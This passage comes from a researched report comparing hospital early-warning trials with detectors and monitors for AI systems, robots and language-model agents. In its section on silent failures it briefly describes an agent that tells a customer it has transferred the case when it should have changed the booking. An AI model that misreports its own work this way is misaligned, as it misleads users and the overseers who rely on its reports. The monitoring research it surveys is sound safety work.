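| Readmitted within 30 days | – | – | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Readmitted within 180 days | – | – | 43.4% | 41.1% |

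The shorter stay in the second trial was the only statistically significant difference, with an average of 8.4 days against 9.4. It was one of several secondary outcomes, so it may be due to chance.

A team nurse phoned the patient's own doctors about 28.7% of the patients with a live alert, but also about 19.6% of those whose alerts stayed hidden. Ward staff had called the team to 16.5% of the hidden-alert patients without prompting. The same staff treated both groups, and their calls to the team had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. The trial therefore tested the alerts against care from staff who had already become much better at asking for help.

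Hiding half of the alerts is a useful design because it isolates the effect of responding to them. Among patients whose alert comes in time, the rescue-rate formula gives the difference between the groups as:

effect of live alerts = *a*(*s* − *u*)

Here *u* includes any help that staff arrange on their own. The groups will do equally well if nobody acts on the alerts or if acting on them is no better than usual care, and a trial that records only deaths cannot distinguish these two cases. False alarms also reduce any difference between the groups, because patients who were never in danger cannot benefit from a rescue.

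Neither trial rules out a worthwhile benefit. By a rough calculation, the first trial's figures are consistent with anything from a one-sixth fall in deaths to a one-third rise, and the range would be wider after accounting for the trial having randomized wards rather than patients. The second trial recorded only 43 deaths. Its researchers had planned it to detect a fall in intensive-care transfers from 20% to 12%, so it could easily have missed a smaller fall.

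### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a US health-care organisation, made the alert one part of a longer procedure. Its Advance Alert Monitor calculates every hour the chance that a ward patient will die or need intensive care in the next 12 hours. At a risk of 8% or more, it alerts a specially trained nurse who works remotely and reads the patient's record first. If the nurse agrees that there is cause for concern, the steps are as follows:

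1. The remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients.
2. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient in a set way and contacts the doctor.
3. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, arrange palliative care, or both.
4. The remote nurse keeps checking that staff follow the procedure.

Ward staff never see the raw alerts, which protects them from alarm fatigue. The system produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

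Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 stays in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the hospital had already started the programme. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme.

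Kaiser differed from St Louis more clearly in what happened after an alert than in how well its detector worked. Kaiser gave each step of the response to a named person and had somebody check that it happened. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.82 and flagged 49% of deteriorations, which was not obviously better than the one in St Louis, although the two detectors predicted slightly different events in different patients.

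The study also looked for harm to patients who triggered no alert, because busy staff might have neglected them. Their risk of death was about the same with and without the programme. This somewhat eases the worry that an alarm makes people less attentive to the cases it misses.

Still, the study was not randomised. Practical considerations largely decided the order in which hospitals joined, and the comparison group included patients from the year before the first one started. Escobar and colleagues could not tell exactly what clinicians did after an alert or when. They compared treatments and vital-sign checks and found no important differences that could explain the lower death rate. They also could not rule out a general change in hospital culture as an explanation.

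Alarms need to come early because a remote nurse, a ward nurse and a doctor must act one after another. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores in 362,926 patient encounters. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for a machine-learning score called eCART, 8 hours for a simple score that nurses can work out by hand, and only 1 hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial product.

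The way hospitals use a score can make up for some of its weaknesses. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital used the Epic index to prompt meetings between a patient's nurse and doctor. When the score crossed a chosen threshold, both received an alert with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. About one alert in five was correct, so they also had to use the meeting to tell real deterioration from false alarms.

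### CONCERN: a warning without a set response

The CONCERN trial casts some doubt on the idea that an alert needs a detailed procedure behind it. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned half of 74 hospital units to a new warning system and half to usual care. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

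CONCERN tracks how often nurses check on patients and write notes. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to do both more often than the rules require, even when the vital signs look normal. A machine-learning model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, visible to every nurse and doctor on the team. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone, and the hospitals kept the same rules for calling for help in both groups.

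The instantaneous risk of death in hospital was 35.6% lower with the icon, and the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly. The preprint also put the ratio of average hospital stays at 0.914, but the corrected ratio is 0.96, meaning stays were about 4% shorter with the icon, as Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*.

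One explanation is that the icon helped nurses relay concerns that standard scores leave out, by showing those concerns on a screen that the doctor already looks at. Staff may then have moved more patients to intensive care in time to save them, which would explain both the extra transfers and the lower risk of death.

The preprint's method of counting deaths makes the size of the benefit uncertain. Its analysis stopped at a patient's first serious event, so someone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Death was the first event in 5.5 of every 1,000 hospital stays with the icon and 9.5 without it, while transfer was the first event in 15.3 and 13.5, respectively. Even if all the extra transferred patients had later died, this would explain less than half of the gap in deaths. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, came first more often under usual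 care, so stopping at the first event may also have hidden some deaths in that group.

The exclusions are harder to assess. The researchers excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the events they were counting. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the researchers would have excluded more dying patients from the icon group than from the other group, making the icon look more effective than it was.

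### What the reviews conclude

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of warning systems outside intensive care and pooled the most comparable ones. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than with standard care:

| Type of system | Odds ratio for death | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 | 0.35 to 2.30 |
| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61 to 2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36 to 1.29 |

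All three ranges include both a large benefit and serious harm. The pooled figures leave out Kaiser's programme, which was not randomised, and CONCERN, which mixed ordinary wards with intensive care. No trial has directly compared the three types. Yin and colleagues therefore advise hospitals against choosing a system by its type of algorithm, because results may also depend on how staff receive an alert and who has to respond.

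Two publications from the US agency AHRQ differ on how much response teams help. The 2024 review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concluded that rapid response systems may greatly reduce deaths in hospital and reduce cardiac arrests even more, but rated the strength of this evidence as low. The agency's shorter guide, last reviewed the same year, reports that these systems slightly reduce cardiac arrests and have no effect on overall hospital deaths.

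The choice of studies probably explains some of the disagreement. The 2024 review covered studies published between 2018 and mid-2023 that had at least one US site, and it found no eligible randomised trials. It therefore relied on weaker designs such as before-and-after comparisons, which would probably have made the teams in MERIT look more effective than they were.

In August 2026 Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues published *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of 21 reviews covering 343 studies. They found good evidence that early warning scores can predict which patients will deteriorate. In emergency departments, for instance, one widely used score had an AUROC of 0.88 for death within 24 hours. The effect of the scores on patients' outcomes was uncertain, and the randomised evidence showed no clear reduction in unplanned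 intensive-care admissions.

### From hospital wards to AI agents

With AI agents, as in hospitals, someone has to act on a warning, so an alert to a remote operator supervising forty delivery vans could fail for the same reasons as a page to a busy charge nurse.

The methods of the hospital trials apply well to AI agents. A developer can run a detector on every agent, hide the alarms in half of the runs and compare how much harm follows. The problem with intensive-care transfers also applies. If an evaluator counts every handover to a human as a failure, an agent that asks for help at the right moment will score worse than one that carries on and succeeds by luck.

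The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Kaiser's patients deteriorated over hours, so a nurse had time to read the record before acting. The van in the first section had 0.4 seconds. A language-model agent about to delete a database falls somewhere in between, because software can hold the command until a person has looked at it.

Hospital alarms also detect familiar kinds of trouble. Kaiser's developers built their model from 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. A detector for unfamiliar situations usually has no examples of the situation it needs to catch. Whoever responds to its alarm may not know what to do, whereas a nurse who sees a falling oxygen level at least knows where to start.

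Another difference is that nurses and doctors look after patients whether or not a computer sends an alert. In the St Louis trial, they called the response team for many patients whose alerts stayed hidden. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody watching it. Its chance of a good outcome without an alarm could be much lower, so an alarm could help more than it can on a well-staffed ward.

Some responses are possible only with software. An operator can pause an agent, which gives people time to think if the situation does not change in the meantime. An operator can also restore an agent and its files to an earlier state, but this will not reverse a payment or recall an email that has already been sent.

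Copying also makes research easier. Doctors can never treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so they need large trials to estimate the effect of a response. A researcher studying AI agents can save a simulated task at the moment of the alarm and run it many times from there, with and without a recovery option. Even a modest difference between *s* and *u* may then be measurable, at least for the situations tested.

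The most serious difference is that an agent is often both the patient and the clinician. A nurse can still think clearly when a patient becomes confused, but an agent that misunderstands its situation may have to interpret the alarm and choose the response itself, and its mistake can affect both. It may dismiss a correct warning because everything looks normal to it, or repair the wrong thing. Giving the decision to a separate supervisor restores some of the nurse's independence, but a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake.

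## Detector tests: accuracy scores and warnings that come in time

Researchers usually test detectors for AI systems by counting correct alarms, whereas in hospital trials of alarms they count deaths. Most of the AI tests use stored data, so nobody responds to the alarm and its timing doesn't affect the outcome.

### The standard test

A researcher trains a model on one collection of images, such as small photographs of animals and vehicles, and keeps some back to serve as familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs can come from a different collection, such as pictures of house numbers. The researcher can also make them by blurring or brightening the familiar images, or by adding tiny changes designed to fool the model. The researcher labels each image "familiar" or "unfamiliar" according to its source, runs the detector on all of them without access to the labels, and then calculates the AUROC or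 the false-alarm rate at 95% recall.

These labels record only an image's origin. They don't show whether the model misread the image, or whether misreading it would hurt anybody. They also contain no timing information, so a test that relies on them can score an alarm as wrong but can't detect that it came too late.

The line between familiar and unfamiliar images is less clear than the labels suggest. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a model on images brightened in steps. The model recognised 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The tester has to decide which of these images count as unfamiliar, and the detector's score depends on that decision.

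### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues proposed a different target. They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs that it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer. A monitor is a component that discards unsafe answers before the rest of the system acts on them. A perfect monitor rejects every input outside the model's scope and accepts all others.

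A perfect detector of unfamiliarity would raise an alarm for a brightened picture of a truck that the model still recognises, which wastes a good answer. It would raise no alarm when the model misreads an ordinary picture of a cat. The standard test lowers a detector's score for flagging the misread cat. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) also describes this defect.

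Guérin and colleagues ran 54 tests, trying two neural networks on each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They first used the images' labels to simulate a flawless unfamiliarity detector. When the unfamiliar images showed objects that the model had no category for, the flawless detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on altered images and malicious changes.

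These figures depend heavily on the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a model misreads 5% of familiar images and every image of an unknown object, and a detector flags all the unknown objects and none of the familiar images. In a test with 1,000 of each, the model makes 1,050 errors and the detector catches 1,000 of them, or 95%. In a test with 10 unknown objects for every 1,000 familiar images, which is closer to ordinary use, the model makes 60 errors. The same detector catches 10 of them, or 17%.

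Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on how they were scored. One of them, Outside-the-Box, flags any input whose internal representation in the network falls outside the range seen in training. It was clearly the most cautious of the six when scored on errors caught, but not when scored on unfamiliar images caught. Researchers who rely on the standard test could therefore choose the wrong monitor.

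Many detectors measure how uncertain a model is, or how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal representation. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither is the same as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch. Such a detector could still help predict errors, even if it is poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

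### Runway images: more errors caught, more good answers lost

The best reply to the 2022 paper has Guérin among its authors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, kept the advice to count errors, but found that a monitor of unfamiliarity can catch more of them than a monitor fitted to the model. Their model locates the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft, and they gave it two simple monitors:

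- The image monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects a picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The model monitor reads values inside the network. It rejects a picture if they fall outside the ranges that correct detections produced in training.

Dario and colleagues tested both on 2,212 ordinary pictures and on 15 copies of that set altered with fog, noise, blur or extra brightness. The image monitor caught more errors in 14 of the 15 altered sets, and in six of them it missed almost none.

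In those six sets, though, it rejected practically every picture. Dividing the published figures by the numbers of wrong and right answers gives a better idea of how well each monitor tells the two apart:

| Pictures | Model's error rate | Image monitor rejects: wrong / right answers | Model monitor rejects: wrong / right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
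| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

A monitor that rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate is responding to image conditions, not to the model's mistakes. The image monitor does this in all four rows. This is still sensible in heavy noise, where the model gets four pictures in five wrong, but in heavy fog the model gets seven in ten right, and the aircraft would lose nearly all of those correct answers. The model monitor is more selective on ordinary and foggy pictures but fails badly in heavy noise, probably because the noise also disrupts the network whose values it reads.

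Dario and colleagues recommend running both, after a separate check that the aircraft is within its approved operating conditions. On ordinary pictures, the three checks together caught about half of the errors but unnecessarily rejected 31% of all pictures, too many for a safety-critical system in the researchers' view. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) also favour two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for confidence, each with its own threshold. Adding the unfamiliarity score helped noticeably on inputs very unlike the training data but only marginally on inputs close to it.

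Counting errors requires a correct answer for every input. A picture of a runway has one, but a robot arm can reach for a box in many acceptable ways, and a bad movement may not cause damage until later.

### A robot arm and five disturbances

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, counted harm instead of errors and took timing into account. In a simulator, they trained an agent by trial and error to pick up a box from a table with a robot arm and move it to a target. Under training conditions, it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They then stopped its learning, changed one thing at a time, and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor or more than 10 cm onto the table.

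| Change | Task completed | Critical drops | Preventable by stopping | Average notice needed (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |
| Total | 285 | 198 | 151 | – |

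The arm sometimes completed the task in an episode that also had a critical drop. With the heavy box, it completed the task in 82 of 100 episodes and had critical drops in 30, so at least 12 episodes had both.

Haider and colleagues fitted the agent with three detectors in turn. The nearest-state detector measures how far the current positions and movements are from the closest ones recorded in training. The sequence detector predicts the next few states from the recent past, and the dynamics detector predicts the next state from the current one and the arm's action. The last two detectors treat a large prediction error as a sign of something unfamiliar.

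They first scored the detectors in the standard way, labelling every time step of a disturbed episode as unfamiliar. These labels are crude. A heavy box looks exactly like a normal one until the gripper touches it, so a detector is penalized for missing something it could not yet have observed. By this measure, the choice of detector seems to matter little, since all three had an average AUROC of 0.89 or 0.90.

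Next, they set each threshold so that the detector raised no alarm on 99% of time steps in undisturbed episodes, and measured how long before the drop each alarm came. With the sphere, the nearest-state and sequence detectors often raised the alarm only after the drop, although each had an AUROC of at least 0.97.

### Replaying each drop to find the deadline

To find out how early an alarm had to come, Haider and colleagues replayed every episode that had ended in a critical drop, starting from the same conditions. One time step before the drop, they replaced the agent's actions with a fallback policy of not moving. If the box still fell, they replayed the episode and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until stopping prevented the drop. This gave them the last recoverable moment for that response. An alarm counted as a true positive only if it came in time.

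The table below gives the range across the three detectors.

| Change | AUROC | Critical drops with a timely alarm | Other episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 | 83–98% | 98–100% |
| Heavy box | 0.76–0.78 | 10–43% | 40–56% |
| Sphere | 0.97–0.98 | 58–81% | 97–98% |
| Box near the edge | 0.73–0.83 | 67–92% | 52–86% |
| Moving box | 0.95–0.98 | 18–32% | 100% |
| Average | 0.89–0.90 | 52–65% | 81–85% |

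AUROC was a poor guide to whether a detector would warn in time. With the moving box, every detector had an AUROC of at least 0.95, but each warned of fewer than a third of the critical drops in time. With the box near the table's edge, AUROC scores were low, but the nearest-state detector warned of 11 of the 12 drops in time.

The averages somewhat understate the detectors' performance because they appear to include drops that stopping could never have prevented. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of episodes only if those drops are counted. With them included, even a flawless detector would have scored 40% for the moving box and 84% on average. Of the 151 preventable drops, the dynamics detector warned in time of about 122 (81%), the sequence detector of about 108 (72%) and the nearest-state detector of about 90 (60%).

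The false-positive rates of 81% to 85% appear to cover only disturbed episodes without a critical drop, so they do not measure how often the detectors would interrupt normal work. In most of these episodes, the detector was right that something had changed, but the change did no serious harm, as with the parade float in the first section. The threshold probably contributed, because a rule that passes 99% of single steps still has many chances to raise an alarm over a whole episode. With 50 independent steps, about 40% of ordinary episodes would contain at least one alarm.

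The dynamics detector raised an alarm in about 227 of the 302 disturbed episodes that had no critical drop. Some of those episodes were failing at the task anyway, but in many others, an arm that stopped at every alarm would have abandoned a job it could have finished safely.

With stopping as the fallback, even a perfect detector could have prevented only 27 of the moving box's 68 critical drops, because the box kept sliding whatever the arm did. Another fallback, such as blocking the box, might have prevented more. The scoring assumes that if stopping works at one moment, it works at every earlier moment. This is reasonable for a box at rest, but a moving box might slide off the table if the arm stopped too soon. Replaying each episode with the arm stopped at the actual alarm would show whether stopping then prevents the drop.

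### The 2025 survey: task relevance and computing time

A year later, Hodge and colleagues warned in their survey that some researchers still confused unfamiliar with dangerous, using a detector's accuracy as a measure of how safely the whole system would operate. They borrow an example from McAllister and colleagues of a ground robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A building with black ceilings is unfamiliar, but ceiling colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions, so the robot should carry on as normal. Hodge and colleagues therefore want detectors, and the scores used to judge them, to take account of the task.

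They also point out that in a safety-critical system, keeping missed cases low may matter more than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms would slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. They add that most research looks at how unfamiliar data affect a single component, not how those effects spread to the rest of the system.

The survey also found that very few of the papers it covers report how long their detector takes to run, and even fewer consider the longest it could take. A detector can pass any offline image test even if it takes a second per picture. In that time, the delivery van in the first section would travel 10 metres, its entire braking distance. More complex detectors tend to be slower, so the harm from a late warning may outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

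Detectors could warn earlier by predicting what will happen next. Hodge and colleagues describe ODDIT, a detector for autonomous ships that uses a simulated copy of the vessel to estimate its next state and then checks whether that state would be unfamiliar. The warning can come before the ship reaches that state, provided the simulation is still accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

### Silent failures in language-model agents

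A language-model agent often misses its goal without producing an error message, which *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) calls a silent failure. For example, the agent may politely tell a customer that it has transferred the case to a colleague when it should have changed the customer's booking. The paper's test collection, SILENT-Bench, contains simulated airline and retail conversations. A run counts as a success only if the customer database ends in the correct state, so the test follows the advice to judge detectors by failures rather than unfamiliarity.

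This detector needs no examples of failure. Just before each action, it measures how far the agent's activations (the numbers inside the network at that point) are from their average in successful runs. That distance, in standard deviations, is the step's score, and a run's score is the highest of its step scores.

Naagarajan and Streif compared this detector with much simpler rules on 660 runs, 64 of which succeeded. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now dated model.

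| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Search for repeated actions and text | 0.670 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.433 |

The number of steps an agent took predicts failure fairly well, because failing agents often worked for longer before giving up. The internal detector's lead over transcript length was statistically clear, but its lead over step count was only half as large, and the planned tests did not cover that comparison. Among failures in which no tool had returned an error either, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.624, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

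The judge did no better than chance because the transcript often did not show whether the run had succeeded. A successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one, and they differed only in a database that the judge could not inspect. A stronger judge without access to the database would face the same obstacle. Naagarajan and Streif cite a June 2026 study by Advani that tested five judges with five prompting methods on a related benchmark, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65.

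On a smaller set of runs, the text detector's AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when another model did, while the internal detector's score barely changed. A good score for a detector that reads transcripts may therefore depend on who the agent is talking to.

False alarms remain the main practical difficulty. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, a combination of internal, text and tool-error signals caught 63% of failures. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, this detector would raise 63 correct alarms and 990 false ones, and the share of false alarms grows as agents improve and fail less often. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

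### When a late warning is still in time

SILENT-Bench includes a replay test much like the one for the robot arm, though it does not measure how early a warning comes. For each failed run, Naagarajan and Streif checked after every step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right final state. The agent made that impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). In the others, it stopped short, and the task was still possible when the conversation ended.

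For most of these failures, an alarm after the run could still allow a recovery if somebody was available to finish the job before the customer's flight left. The other 11% need an alarm before the agent makes the damaging change. A run's score can come from a step after that change, so the AUROC of 0.787 does not measure how often the warning would have been early enough.

The share of irreversible failures also varies widely. With the same agent, it was 36% for the airline tasks and 2% for the retail tasks. It was 87% for GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of a newer benchmark. A developer cannot assume that a late alarm is good enough without checking the specific agent and task.

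Replay also exposed a flaw in tests that ask a method to name the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of runs by Llama agents, a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. The rule scored well because most of these failures had no decisive step, and the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. Among failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, the rule was right about as often as chance. Some published methods clearly beat such rules on other data, but a method that has only learned to name the last step would be of little use to an agent trying to repair its work.

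### What an offline test can establish

An offline test can show that a detector is not worth installing, for example because it is no better than counting steps. It can also compare detectors fairly if each has a realistic threshold and the test scores errors or harm.

With a simulator and a chosen response, a detector test can also estimate *d*, the chance of a timely warning. In the robot test, the estimate was about 62% of all critical drops for the dynamics detector and 76% for a perfect detector. These are upper limits on the share of drops that stopping could have prevented. The test cannot show whether an operator would act on the alarm, or whether a response would work on a real arm with a real box.

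Tests on recorded data without a simulator are more limited, because the recorded events don't change in response to the alarm. A log may show that an alarm came ten seconds before a collision, but not whether braking at that moment would have caused a different collision.

All these estimates also depend on which disturbances the researchers thought of. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that a disturbance is no longer truly unknown once someone defines it for a test. Leaving out only the moving box would raise the dynamics detector's average rate of timely warning from 65% to 74%, and nobody knows how often a real robot would meet something like it.

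## Experiments on robots and vehicles that respond to an alarm

In a closed-loop experiment, an alarm changes what the machine does next, and researchers record how the episode ends. The result depends on every step from warning to outcome. To find out which step made the difference, researchers have to hold the others fixed, for example by giving the same alarm to two robots that respond to it differently.

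### Driving on unfamiliar roads

For an early set of experiments, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained driving models in one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that the training had not included. They proposed a separate score for each ability:

- Detection: how closely a model's uncertainty tracks its accidents and traffic violations.
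- Recovery: the share of unfamiliar scenes it gets through where models that ignore uncertainty fail.
- Adaptation: how much its success rate rises as an expert demonstrates what to do.

Their own method trains several copies of a model on recordings of expert driving. Copy k gives each possible route y a score, log q_k(y|x), for how likely an expert would be to drive it in scene x. The copies tend to agree on familiar roads, so a wide spread of scores suggests an unfamiliar one. The more cautious version of the planner picks the route whose lowest score is highest:

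y* = argmax_y min_k log q_k(y|x)

Suppose three copies score a route straight across a roundabout at −1, −1 and −20, and the route around it at −4, −5 and −4. A planner that relied on only the first copy would drive straight across, while this planner goes around.

The cautious planner had a higher success rate than a single copy on odd turns (87% versus 74%), hills (88% versus 70%) and roundabouts (42% versus 20%). The effect on safety is less clear. A version that averages the copies' scores also completed more trips on odd turns than the single copy, but it committed about 40% more infractions per kilometre. Both infraction rates are very imprecise.

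The planner used its cautious rule on every road, so these results don't show what an alarm would add. The recovery score counts only scenes in which other models fail, so a method's score doesn't drop when it crashes in scenes that the others handle.

### Keeping escape routes open

A language model can often judge whether a strange object is dangerous, but a drone may travel a long way before the answer arrives. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, paired a slow language model with a fast detector, which compares a description of the scene with descriptions from normal flights. The system works as follows:

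1. During normal flight, the planner keeps calculating a route to the goal and routes to one or more safe regions, such as a field or a rooftop.
2. The routes to the safe regions must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest the language model may take to answer.
3. When the detector raises an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch while the language model works.
4. The drone then turns off towards the region the language model has chosen, or resumes its flight if the anomaly is harmless.

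Suppose the drone can still reach the field if it turns within one second, but the answer takes 1.5 seconds. If it flies on as normal, it will miss its last chance to turn for the field before the answer arrives. On the shared stretch, the drone usually slows down and descends, which extends that deadline and keeps both the field and the rooftop within reach for the full 1.5 seconds.

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights with a dangerous anomaly and compared three planners that used the same detector and language model, so the differences in their results came from the planning. A planner that looked for an escape route only after the language model answered reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. One that kept routes open but ignored the time the model took to answer reached it in 23%. The full method, which kept routes open and accounted for that delay, reached it in 100%.

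Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region if a safe plan exists at the start, the model of its motion is exact and the answer arrives within K seconds. The 100% figure therefore follows from the design and doesn't show whether the language model chose well. In a separate test on scenes described in text, GPT-4 called for a response to 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

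GPT-4 was also too slow. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when the researchers queried it from the drone's computer. For flights with a real drone, they used GPT-3.5, which took about 3 seconds. Both models are now dated, but any model that reasons for longer needs a longer shared stretch. The delivery van in the first section would have almost no time for such a stretch.

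### Detectors that leave the response to others

Many newer robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models succeed at up to 80–90% of the tasks they were trained on but only 30–60% of new ones. These robots meet new tasks all the time, so a detector that treated every new task as a failure would be of little use. The paper's detector, also called SAFE, therefore learns from the model's internal activations during both successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks that the detector had not been trained on, its average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative.

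SAFE sets its threshold so that no more than a chosen share of successful runs ever raise an alarm. This avoids the problem in Haider and colleagues' test, where a low false-alarm rate per time step added up over an episode. The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, which is doubtful for a new task.

After an alarm in *SAFE*, either the robot abandons the task or a human takes over. The FIPER detector (Römer et al., 2025) raises an alarm based on how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how uncertain its actions are. Chen (2026) points out in *AEGIS* that neither project reports how many failing runs end in recovery.

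### AEGIS: handing over to a stronger model

AEGIS combines a detector much like SAFE with a response to its alarms. A *policy* (a model that chooses a robot's movements) with 450 million parameters controls a simulated robot arm, and a model about nine times larger is on standby. The detector estimates the risk of failure from the smaller model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.76 when judged on the first 30% of each episode.

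If the risk crosses a threshold after the first fifth of the episode, the larger model takes over for at least 30 time steps. It hands back control once the risk has stayed low for a while. Chen also limited the number of handovers per episode.

Chen ran 700 episodes, made up of ten tasks with 70 starting points each. The small model alone failed in 646 of them. The other arrangements began from the same starting points:

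| Use of the larger model | Failures recovered (of 646) | Successes lost (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm (AEGIS) | 65 (10.1%) | 10 |
| Same amount, at times chosen without the detector | 30 (4.6%) | 17 |
| Same rate of handovers, at random steps | 33 (5.1%) | 10 |
| Throughout the episode | 206 (31.9%) | 8 |

In the first three rows, the larger model was active for a similar share of steps (38% for AEGIS). The three methods therefore used roughly the same amount of computation, though Chen estimated this from the size of the models and did not measure it. AEGIS recovered from about twice as many failures as the other two methods, so the timing of the switch to the larger model affects recovery.

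AEGIS's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the simulator can give different results from the same starting point. Chen had repeat runs for 212 of the 700 starting points. In 2,000 random selections among the repeats, AEGIS always stayed ahead, but its typical lead over the handovers in the second row fell from 5.4 percentage points to 2.5.

Chen attributes the gain to timing, but the experiment supports the slightly broader conclusion that AEGIS acted in the right episodes, at the right moments within them, or both. The gain did not come simply from acting earlier, because the handovers in the second row were spread over the episode in the same way as those of AEGIS. A direct test of timing would delay the same handover by a few more steps each time, much as Haider and colleagues did with stopping the arm.

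Handing over partway through an episode also seems to waste much of the larger model's ability. Running the larger model from start to finish on a randomly chosen 38% of episodes would recover about 12% of failures (0.38 × 31.9%), slightly more than AEGIS does, without any detector. One possible reason is that the larger model often takes over when the arm is already in a bad position.

The last column matters more for robots that succeed more often. AEGIS recovered 10% of failures but lost 19% of successes, which was a net gain only because the small model nearly always failed. At the same percentages, AEGIS would lower the success rate of any model that fails less than about 65% of the time. That threshold is rough because it is based on only 54 successes.

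In a pilot with 41 failures, AEGIS recovered 66%, which Chen attributes to a small and easier set of episodes. In the main experiment, a method that returns to an earlier point and tries again recovered 15.5% of failures, more than AEGIS did. Chen says in one place that this method uses the small model and in another that it uses a strong one, so it's unclear whether going back works better than calling for help.

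### InFeR: turning away from the unfamiliar region

Some detectors can show which part of an image triggered the alarm. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) tested whether this information helps a real four-legged robot recover. They trained the robot's navigation model on 30 hours of human-guided travel, using a method that makes the model's internal values unusual when an image is unfamiliar. Grad-CAM, a standard technique, then identifies the parts of the image that caused a high unfamiliarity score.

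If the unfamiliar region is on the left or right, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and asks for help.

The researchers compared this with a version that had the same detector but chose its recovery movements at random. Each version faced each problem 20 times:

| Problem | Detected (both versions) | Handled, using location | Handled, random movements |
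|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | 20 | 19 | 15 |
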